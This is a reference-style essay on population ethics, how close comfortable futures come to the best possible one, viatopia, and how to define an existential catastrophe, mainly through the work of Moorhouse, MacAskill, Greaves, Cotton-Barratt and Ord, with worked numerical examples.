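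On some views, the value of an outcome depends on average welfare instead of the total. Extinction is then bad only if future people would be better off than the average of everyone else who ever lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines how this comparison depends on the size and welfare of that background population. If 100 billion background lives have an average welfare of 10, adding 900 billion future lives at 20 raises the overall average to 19, while adding them at 5 lowers it to 5.5. On these views, extinction would be better than the second future, even though everyone in that future would have a life worth living. If the background contained 100 trillion lives with the same average, perhaps because animals or aliens count, either future would change the average by less than 0.1.

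On person-affecting views, the value of an outcome depends on whether it is better or worse for particular people. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and judged the second many times worse because of the lives that would never follow. On a narrow person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the main difference is the deaths of the last 1%. Many people who hold such views still think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. On their view, if everyone in the example dictatorship were yet to be born, its billion prisoners would count against it but its nine billion contented people would not count in its favour, so it would rank below a painless extinction.

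How humanity dies out also matters. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) separates the value of extinction itself from the value of the process, which depends on suffering, consent, design, legitimacy and reversibility. A narrow person-affecting view might find no victims if the last few people freely chose to have no children, but there would be billions of victims if a small group secretly killed everyone with a painless gas.

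In another of Akova's cases, everyone chooses to upload their mind into a digital heaven, and biological humanity disappears. This can be good on a narrow person-affecting view if the uploads are the same people as before. If they are new people, it can still be good on some wide person-affecting views, which compare the welfare of different people, because the uploads are better off than those they replaced. Someone who regards the uploads as morally valuable successors would not call this extinction.

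Suffering-focused views rank mixed futures lower than other views do. On the strictest of them, only suffering matters, so any future that contains suffering is worse than an empty universe. People with strongly suffering-focused views need not work for extinction, though. Many would rather improve the futures in which humanity survives, partly because cooperating with people who want humanity to last may achieve more than fighting them.

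Counting animals can reverse the ranking even on a total view. A free society might have 10 billion happy people whose lives are worth 1 unit each and 100 billion farmed animals whose lives are worth −0.2 units each. Its total would be −10 billion units, so it would rank below extinction for as long as the farming continued. But human extinction would leave wild animals with nobody who might one day help them, and a misaligned AI that caused it could create suffering minds throughout the universe. Even someone who would prefer an empty universe to a human one therefore has little reason to welcome an AI takeover.

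## How far is a comfortable future from the best one possible?

A future can avoid extinction, tyranny and mass suffering and still fall far short of the best humanity could achieve. In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a world most people would call a utopia probably achieves only a small fraction of the possible value. The scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best feasible future) comes from this essay.

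A mostly-great future scores at least 0.5 on that scale, and a near-best future, or eutopia, at least 0.9. Each moral view has its own best feasible future, because people with different values rank the same futures differently. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only religious devotion could each regard the other's eutopia as nearly worthless.

### Common-sense utopia

In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, living on Earth or beyond it as they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many communities and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, people settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

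Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose might say that this world lacks nothing important. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that attitude "easygoing liberalism". They doubt it partly because most societies since the invention of agriculture have had some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see these things as wrong.

Many people think the present world contains a wrong on that scale, though they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality. If any of them is right, billions of people are living through a moral catastrophe without recognising it. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might also fail to recognise a moral catastrophe in their own world.

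### Losses that nobody would notice

Population size is the simplest example. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times as valuable as one solar system of them. Nobody in a small utopia would feel the loss, since the missing people don't exist and wouldn't have made anyone else better off.

A larger population isn't better on every view, however. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. Suppose that level is 5. A hundred billion people with a welfare of 8 are worth 300 billion units, while a trillion people with a welfare of 4 are worth minus a trillion. On the total view, the second population is five times as good as the first. A civilisation that chose its population by the wrong theory could lose nearly all the value it could have achieved, or do harm, even if all its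 members were glad to be alive.

Digital minds may eventually far outnumber biological ones, and society could go wrong by giving them too few rights or too many. If people own them as they own software today, the minds could be much worse off than they might have been, even if they don't suffer. Owning such a mind may also be wrong even if it enjoys its work. But if digital minds can vote and multiply faster than humans, they will soon control most elections. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might see that as losing almost everything worthwhile.

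Theories of wellbeing agree on most practical questions today. Hedonists think wellbeing consists of good experiences, objective-list theorists add things such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists think it consists of getting what you want. All three can support better health care, because health helps with nearly everything. But an advanced civilisation could design minds whose lives go very well according to one theory and badly according to the others. It might fill other star systems with machines that feel permanent bliss but have no knowledge and love nobody. A hedonist could consider that future close to ideal, while an objective-list theorist could think it has almost no value.

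How space is divided could also determine most of the future's value early, because the first wave of settlement may claim nearly all the resources that civilisation will ever reach. If space is first come, first served, a few aggressive groups could take most of the stars. Dividing it equally among everyone then alive would give galaxies to some people who have no use for them or who plan to do harm with them. Some environmentalists might want to leave most of the cosmos untouched, which people who prefer flourishing planets to barren ones would consider a waste.

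Impatience is a less obvious danger. Suppose a society values each year's welfare 2% less than the previous year's, and it can gain one unit of welfare next year by giving up half a unit every year from year 300 to year 1,000,000. It accepts the trade because the discounted loss is only about 0.06 units, even though the undiscounted loss is about 500,000 units.

People could remain content in any of these cases, and they might design their children to be satisfied with whatever they had. Contentment is therefore poor evidence that a civilisation has achieved most of what it could. Some of the losses, however, are losses only if a disputed moral theory is true.

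### Multiplying and adding

One mistake can do this much damage if the things that make a future good multiply rather than add. For example, a vast population has no welfare if none of its members can feel anything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model. Take five factors, which might include population, variety and the treatment of digital minds. Give each one a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely and no connection between the factors. The value of the future is their product:

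*V* = *X*₁ × *X*₂ × *X*₃ × *X*₄ × *X*₅

Each factor averages ½, and because the factors are independent, their product averages (½)⁵ = 1⁄32, or about 0.03. The median is about 0.009 and the 75th percentile is only 0.034, but the 99.9th is about 0.48, so a small number of excellent futures account for much of the average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future in this model, but their definition puts it at the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. With 0.64, a mostly-great future must score at least 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures do. With 0.48, the share is about 1.5%.

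A single bad score can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Raising the one bad score to 0.9 would raise the product to about 0.64. They compare this to a person who has good health, friends and money but suffers from severe depression. Only the depression keeps that person from an excellent life, yet their wellbeing may be closer to average than to excellent.

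The result depends on multiplying the five factors together and treating them as independent. If they are instead averaged with equal weight, a low score on one removes at most a fifth of the total. The factors might also rise and fall together, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may handle other moral questions well too. The table applies the 99.99th-percentile definition to each case.

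| How five factors combine | Average score | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 62% |

The random scores are also an assumption. If a decent society could reliably score 0.9 on every factor, its overall score would be 0.59 with five factors but only 0.12 with twenty. The model shows how a good-looking future could be worth little, but not how likely that is.

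A more serious problem is that the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, since multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. A civilisation that spread suffering animals or miserable digital minds across the galaxy could easily have negative value. If the factor for digital minds is −0.5 and the other four are each 0.5, the product is about −0.03. Raising the other four to 0.9 lowers the product to about −0.33. Making a civilisation larger and more capable can therefore make the future worse if the civilisation treats its minds badly.

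Allowing negative scores doesn't fix the model, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive value. A better model might subtract the bad from the good and then multiply by the size of the civilisation. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely.

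### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, on that view, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and easygoing if a wide range does. To be more exact, they consider all the futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do now to bring about whatever is best. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of those futures are mostly great by its standards.

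On linear views, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value.

Even filling every galaxy with free and happy people might fall far short of the best possible future, because some uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than others. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. We can infer little from human memories about minds that nobody has built, but even a small chance of a very large difference in value makes the expected difference large. If there is a 10% chance that some arrangement is a thousand times as valuable as ordinary happiness, its expected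 value is at least a hundred times as high. On a linear view, a near-best future would then require civilisation to use most of its resources in almost exactly the right way.

Many people find linear views fanatical and think that value must have a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. The universe is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range any smooth curve is nearly linear.

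The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that *x* solar systems full of happy people are worth:

*v(x)* = 1 − 2⁻ˣ

One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5 and ten are worth 0.999, so it seems easy to do well if there is no suffering. To account for suffering, the more natural method, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, is to apply the curve to the good things and the bad things separately, and then subtract. If a civilisation fills 10²² star systems and one of them is full of suffering, its future is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With two such systems, its value falls to 0.25. A mostly-great future would therefore have to be free of suffering to about one part in 10²².

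The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good and then apply the curve. One bad system in 10²² then makes no noticeable difference, and the view really is easygoing. But it also implies that a future with a million galaxies of happiness exactly balanced by a million galaxies of misery is no better than extinction, and that adding one common-sense utopia would raise its value from 0 to 0.5 and make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. They also warn that if such a view sets no lower limit on value, even a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a near-best one, and extinction may be preferable to taking that risk.

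They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. This is a good reply to the assumption that a ceiling on value makes a comfortable future nearly ideal. But counting the kinds of formula that turn out fussy doesn't show how likely each is to be true. Someone who feels surer about common-sense utopia than about a million balanced galaxies could reasonably keep the easygoing view and accept its strange result.

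MacAskill has since proposed another kind of ceiling in *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft. The paper begins with a problem for most theories of population ethics. Raising everyone in a world of varied, excellent lives to the welfare of the best-off person would improve that world. Replacing everyone with copies of that person would then leave the level of welfare unchanged. On most theories, the world of copies is therefore just as good as the improved world and better than the original, varied one, a conclusion MacAskill thinks is wrong.

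On the saturation view, an experience adds value to its own type and to very similar types, and further near-copies eventually add less and less. The best future therefore contains a huge range of wonderful experiences. The view sets an upper limit on how much value a future can have, but common-sense utopia may still be far below that limit, because ordinary human lives would presumably cover only a small part of the range.

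### Would it be worth risking utopia?

On a linear view, a common-sense utopia confined to one solar system is worth far less than a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Most people would be appalled by that trade. Their reaction is some evidence against linear views, but people also find it hard to imagine how much larger one good future can be than another, and they may be objecting to the act of gambling with everyone's lives.

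Someone unsure which view is correct needs a way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal credence to three views and has two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. In the last two rows of the table, the eutopia is the best feasible future and the dystopia is the worst.

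| | Linear view | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

A simple average gives the safe option 0.53 and the ambitious option about −333. But this average treats the step from extinction to the best feasible future as equally important on every view, which leads to odd results. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If someone had been using this method to make a choice of fixed size, the discovery would have cut the weight of the linear view more than a billionfold.

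Other methods give different answers. One adjusts each view for how widely its values are spread, which puts the safe option slightly ahead. Another compares the views in pairs, using the cases on which they agree, and strongly favours the ambitious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which method is right. A person can therefore accept that common-sense utopia is probably a small fraction of what is possible and still lack a good argument for risking it.

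That fraction also doesn't measure how life in the utopia would feel. Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future that scores near 0 need not be bleak. A commenter there would prefer to improve society step by step, because a civilisation that aims for a perfect future and misses might end up with nothing. Moorhouse hopes that the two approaches mostly recommend the same actions. For example, concentrating power in a few hands looks bad under both. But they could conflict, since the best small step may lead away from the best future.

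### Would people find the target anyway?

Even a narrow target can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people would aim for a near-best future, or reach one by trading with each other.

The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone with power comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it. People already agree on the value of many things, such as health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences in how they reason could lead them to very different views as they reflect more.

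Past moral progress is only modest evidence that people will converge. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds designed never to complain couldn't protest either.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find new arguments, but people might not ask them what is right, or might ignore the answer. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may be so strange that few people want to follow them. Without such truths, people have no obvious reason to reach exactly the same conclusions. Even two committed hedonists might disagree about which possible experience is best, and on a fussy view, each could lose most of the future's value because of that disagreement.

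Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Groups could also use the same resources to serve different values. For example, hedonists and people who prize wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

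Compromise can leave both sides better off than a contest, even when their aims conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a dispute between people who want to end the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists who want to preserve nature. If they compete and each side has an even chance of total victory, worth 100, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, keeping some of every kind and removing those the ecologists would miss least. If each side considers that about 60% as good as victory, both get about 60 for certain.

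Trade works less well between groups with linear values, because neither is ever satisfied with a small share. If two groups each want to fill the universe with a different kind of mind, the best they can do may be to split the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic goals, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of those who always want more resources. Those altruists would still have to agree on what is good.

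Threats could turn the same bargaining into a disaster. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who care about them hand over resources. If people carry out even a few such threats, the suffering could outweigh most of the good on any view that weighs suffering heavily. If nobody carries them out, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider except the linear ones. Trade could also fail if only a few people hold power, or if a majority bans something a minority values highly.

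They think civilisation would be unlikely to reach a mostly-great future if nobody cared about doing what is best. People pursuing their own interests have made the world much richer, but they would have little reason to create good lives for others and might create miserable servants for themselves.

These arguments changed MacAskill's forecast. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10% and has since settled on 5–10%. The estimate is a personal judgement, but it shows how the same narrow target could be nearly out of reach or fairly likely, depending on people's ability to agree or bargain.

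### Viatopia

People who don't know what the best future looks like may still be able to get into a good position to find it. MacAskill, who introduced this idea in 2025, calls that position viatopia. He suggested that it would have very low existential risk and room for many moral outlooks, and that people would make major decisions carefully while keeping many possible futures open.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes viatopia as an intermediate stage in which a society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. Ord's proposed long reflection is one possible version of viatopia.

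MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations have found most such ideals repellent. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this isn't enough during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will appear at once and people will have to choose, for example, between curing diseases sooner and having more time to prepare.

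He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want. For a society, the equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. To choose its direction well, society would also need to keep its options open, help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time.

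Some of these conditions are in tension. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions, but rules that nobody can change are a form of lock-in. People may also disagree about whether society is on track, since they disagree about what future it should aim for. A period of reflection is easier to agree on than a final goal, especially if Bostrom is right that even a delay of several million years would waste little of humanity's potential.

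Charbel Raphael, replying to MacAskill, doubts that any single approach is best. He would combine local experiments in better ways of living, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared goal. He considers the shared goal the hardest part, because common values usually emerge from history rather than design. Still, he thinks the United Nations Charter shows that countries can agree on a direction without becoming alike.

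Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, part of MacAskill's later work, makes a more specific proposal for coordination. It concerns things many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but few will pay for alone. Suppose a thousand people each have one dollar. Each gets one unit of benefit from spending it on themselves, and 0.01 units from every dollar anyone spends on the moral cause. Acting alone, everyone spends their dollar on themselves. If all agree to contribute, each receives 10 units instead of one. Even fairly selfish people could therefore choose to spend most of their resources on moral aims if they had a reliable way to make and keep such an agreement.

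A common-sense utopia might be a viatopia. Its people could still discover what they were missing and change course if they kept debating how to live and had not yet divided up the stars or designed their children to be content with what they had.

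## How much must be lost before an AI outcome counts as an existential catastrophe?

If humanity used AI to build common-sense utopia but could then never move beyond it, this would be an existential catastrophe on some definitions, even though everyone was wonderfully happy, because the best feasible future might have been far better. Bostrom's definition requires a "drastic" loss of potential but gives no figure, and people who work on AI risk have taken this to mean losing anything from a tenth to nine-tenths of it. Ord also leaves the threshold vague, though he expects an existential catastrophe to destroy the greater part of humanity's potential and leave very little.

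Greaves tries to define existential catastrophe precisely. Under most of the definitions she considers, it is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. Such an event might destroy value that the future would actually have contained, value that we could reasonably expect it to contain, or humanity's potential.

### Loss of actual value

On the simplest definition, an existential catastrophe causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This measure leaves out anything that doesn't depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we will never meet. We also don't need to decide which futures have zero value, because only differences between futures matter.

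A definition based on value can correctly identify when an existential catastrophe happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the eruption was the existential catastrophe, but the regime's takeover did most of the damage.

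However, actual value depends on how history turns out. In one of Greaves's examples, someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom and which people are later born, and a century later the effects lead to a permanent dictatorship. On this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that a little strange but perhaps acceptable. It doesn't give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers, since walking past could just as easily have led to the same result. We could instead require the loss to be reasonably predictable, but then we would be judging events by what people could expect, which is simpler to do directly.

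### Loss of expected value

The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of it. In plain notation, Greaves's more exact test is that an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if:

*EV*(now) − *EV*(*C*) > *α* × [*EV*(now) − *EV*(*X*)]

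*EV*(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence, *EV*(*C*) is its expected value if *C* happens, and *EV*(*X*) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The threshold *α* (alpha) is the fraction that must be lost. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't consider this vagueness a flaw, because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way.

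She tests the definition on a case called "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing it. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover and will be worth 0 if the regime lasts or 100 if people escape. The takeover cuts the future's expected value from 100 to 1, a loss of 99%, which is above either threshold. If people did escape, a definition based on actual value would imply that no existential catastrophe had occurred. The takeover would still be an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition, which fits how hard people should have tried to prevent it.

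Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a second existential catastrophe could follow the takeover. If the takeover cut expected value from 100 to 1, losing the last hope of escape would cut it from 1 to 0. The second loss is only a ninety-ninth the size of the first, but it removes all the expected value that remained. An existential catastrophe can therefore be small in absolute terms if things were already bad.

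Another of Greaves's cases, "secret lock-in", shows that we also need to be careful about how we calculate *EV*(*C*). A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to bring it down. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this until, later, everyone else finds out. Most people would say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it.

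Suppose that before the discovery people reasonably think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. If a permanent regime makes the future worth 0 and a temporary one leaves it worth 100, the expected value is 90. There are two ways to calculate what the discovery does to it:

- **Conditioning** means working out what people should expect once they learn that the discovery has happened. The expected value falls to about 0, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.
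- **Counterfactual imaging** means working out what the discovery would cause. Finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't make a regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 90.

Greaves prefers imaging, though she doesn't think much depends on it in practice. People can't reduce the chance of discovering that the regime is permanent without also reducing the chance of good news about it.

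Even with imaging, the answer depends on how we describe the event. If the event is "a permanent dictatorship takes over", the expected value falls from 100 to 0. If the event is only "a dictatorship takes over", and people's evidence gives a 10% chance that it will be permanent, the expected value falls to 90, which is not a catastrophe at either threshold. Anyone who applies the test to an AI takeover will have to decide how much of the outcome to include in the description.

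The test also depends on when people apply it. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. If someone applies the test using the evidence available in 2023, the dictatorship makes no difference to expected value, because that evidence already includes it. One solution is to use the evidence people had before the event.

Greaves considers replacing evidence with objective chances, meaning how likely things really are regardless of what anyone knows. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and such a figure can make sense even if the laws of physics had already determined the result. But these chances come from theories of large-scale events, and it is unclear whether the relevant theory belongs to biology, psychology or social science. Greaves tentatively prefers evidence because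 this uncertainty complicates the use of objective chances.

Her version based on objective chances does have an advantage for gradual disempowerment, because it compares expected value at two dates instead of looking for a single event. Suppose five successive changes each destroy 40% of the remaining expected value. None reaches the 50% threshold, but together they destroy about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). A test based on single events would miss this loss unless we treated the whole process as one event.

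### Why "potential" reduces to expected value

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Greaves considers three possible meanings of "potential" and concludes that only expected value is satisfactory.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, then no potential has been lost in the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, because the best future could still follow an escape. Even extinction might not reduce potential, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly. Dismissing such a fluctuation as too unlikely to matter makes potential depend on probabilities, which is a step towards expected value.

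Alternatively, potential might mean how well things would go if humanity took the best possible course. Suppose people could easily overthrow a dictator by all refusing to work on the same day, but almost certainly never will. Their potential in this sense would still be very high. Greaves objects that many scenarios are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to do what is best.

The remaining option is to weight every possible future by its probability, which gives expected value. The small chance of escape then makes only a small difference, as it should. Greaves therefore thinks that using the term "expected value" in the definition is less confusing, although she doesn't claim that her argument is conclusive.

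Loss of expected value is a good way to identify catastrophes, but it leaves out a society's ability to improve its prospects, which the word "potential" captures. Suppose one society has permanently settled for a future worth 0.05 on a scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). Another is still free to choose its direction, and has a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 95% chance of one worth nothing. Both have an expected value of 0.05, but only the second could raise it by choosing well.

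### Does the loss have to be permanent?

In Greaves's case of "short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates more people in the 21st century than the total expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

Suppose the future after 2200 is worth 100 and the sadist's torture before then is worth −100. The total falls from 100 to 0, just as it would if humanity went extinct, so the torture counts as an existential catastrophe by the expected-value test. But anyone alive in 2200 would have the same prospects as if it had never happened.

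Greaves's preferred definition excludes this case by requiring a permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. She doesn't think the torture is any less bad than a permanent loss of the same size. She considers the case unrealistic and wants to focus the term on the dangers people worry about, which would lower the value of the whole future. If AI systems could one day run huge numbers of conscious minds at high speed, a short episode of vast suffering might become more realistic, and there would be less reason to exclude it.

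The permanence condition could also exclude some cases of human extinction. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves's paper, argues that extinction would be only a temporary loss if another intelligent species later evolved and did about as well as humans. He estimates that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humanity, there would be only about a 0.05% chance that no such species ever appeared. This assumes that one would take 132 million years to evolve on average and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years:

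*e*^(−1,000 ÷ 132) ≈ 0.0005

The average waiting time is little more than a guess. Grilo bases it on the 66 million years between that impact and the present, but we could only have observed a history in which intelligence did evolve. His general point doesn't depend on the exact figure, and it matters for AI because a misaligned AI that wiped out humanity would probably still be there to stop any later species from taking control.

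### Existential eucatastrophe

An event can greatly increase the future's expected value as well as destroy most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases it an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". The origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have made the planet's future far more valuable than anyone could have expected beforehand. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible case and lists friendly advanced AI among possible future ones.

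If people did escape the dictatorship, despite the small chance of doing so, an existential catastrophe would have been followed by an existential eucatastrophe. Expected value would have fallen from 100 to 1 and then risen back to 100.

Reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope can be the same thing. Suppose countries have an even chance of agreeing on how to control advanced AI. The future is worth 0.15 if they do and 0.01 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.08. An agreement would raise that by 87.5%, and a final breakdown of the talks would lower it by as much. Greaves requires a eucatastrophe to add an amount at least comparable to the existing expected value, so the agreement would plausibly qualify. The breakdown would be a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Anything that made agreement more likely would therefore reduce the risk and increase the hope by the same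 amount.

When a good outcome is already nearly certain, failing to reach it can be a catastrophe even though reaching it would not be a eucatastrophe. If the chance of agreement were already 99%, the expected value would be about 0.149. Reaching the agreement would then add less than 1%, but failing would destroy about 93%. The reverse is also possible. Greaves thinks we could call settling another planet a eucatastrophe without calling never settling one a catastrophe, because never settling one is not an event.

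### The baseline matters as much as the threshold

Greaves measures a loss against what people could expect before the event, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as measuring it against the best future humanity could reach. On that reading, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe.

The following example, made for this reference, shows how much depends on this choice. Its starting point comes from Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), in which MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, and that the future will be worth 0.1 on average if it does. The expected value today is therefore:

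0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08

The table assumes that the arrival of advanced AI permanently settles the value of the future. It uses Greaves's two thresholds to compare five possible results with today's prospects and with the best feasible future.

| Value of the AI outcome | Change from today's prospects (0.08) | Catastrophe by that baseline? | Shortfall from the best feasible future (1) | Catastrophe by that baseline? |
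|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −95% | Yes, at both thresholds | 99.6% | Yes, at both thresholds |
| 0.01 | −87.5% | Only at *α* = 50% | 99% | Yes, at both thresholds |
| 0.05 | −37.5% | No | 95% | Yes, at both thresholds |
| 0.2 | +150% | No, a eucatastrophe | 80% | Only at *α* = 50% |
| 0.6 | +650% | No, a eucatastrophe | 40% | No |

If the baseline is today's prospects, an outcome is a catastrophe if it is worth less than 0.04 at the 50% threshold, or less than 0.008 at the 90% threshold. If the baseline is the best feasible future, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 0.1. Changing the baseline therefore moves the cutoff by a factor of 12.5, compared with a factor of 5 for changing the threshold.

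The outcome worth 0.2 is the oddest, because it counts as an existential eucatastrophe by one standard and an existential catastrophe by the other. It would be two and a half times as good as what we can expect today, but it would waste 80% of what was feasible.

Using today's prospects as the baseline also has a problem, because people disagree about what those prospects are. An optimist who expects a 90% chance of a future worth 0.6 has a baseline of 0.54. The outcome worth 0.05 loses about 91% of that, so for them it is a catastrophe at either threshold. A pessimist who expects a 99% chance of a worthless future and a 1% chance of one worth 0.1 has a baseline of 0.001, so for them the same outcome is worth fifty times the baseline. The two may agree about what the AI has done and how good the result is, and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

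MacAskill often uses a third standard. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he treats humanity as not having survived if anything in the near term, whether or not it causes extinction, locks in a future of almost no value. He thinks people often use "existential catastrophe" this way. This standard doesn't depend on how optimistic anyone was beforehand, but someone still has to decide how close to 0 the future's value must be. A future worth 0.01 might count as a catastrophe, but one worth 0.05 probably wouldn't.

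The value assigned to extinction can also change which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Suppose that if humanity died out, aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe and produce 0.04 units of value, but that a misaligned AI would keep them out and produce nothing. If humanity's prospects are worth 0.08, extinction now loses only 0.04, and this loss is Greaves's benchmark. An AI takeover loses 0.08, or 200% of the benchmark. The outcome worth 0.05 loses 0.03, which is 75% of the benchmark instead of 37.5%, so it becomes a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. To avoid this complication when he allows for aliens, MacAskill sets zero at a takeover by unconscious AI systems with worthless goals.

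The benchmark fails if extinction would be an improvement. Suppose someone thinks the future is worth −10 on average because of the suffering in it, while extinction is worth 0. At the 50% threshold, the right-hand side of Greaves's test becomes 0.5 × (−10 − 0), or −5. Every event that doesn't improve the future by at least 5 units would then count as an existential catastrophe, including events that make no difference. Greaves accepts that people with such views would need a different benchmark. If they prefer extinction only because humans harm animals, for example, they could measure the loss by the value of human lives alone.

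### Is a pleasant catastrophe an insight or a misuse of the word?

If loss is measured against the best feasible future, a free, peaceful and happy world can count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody living in it would notice one. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, gives the example of a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies but never spreads to other stars.

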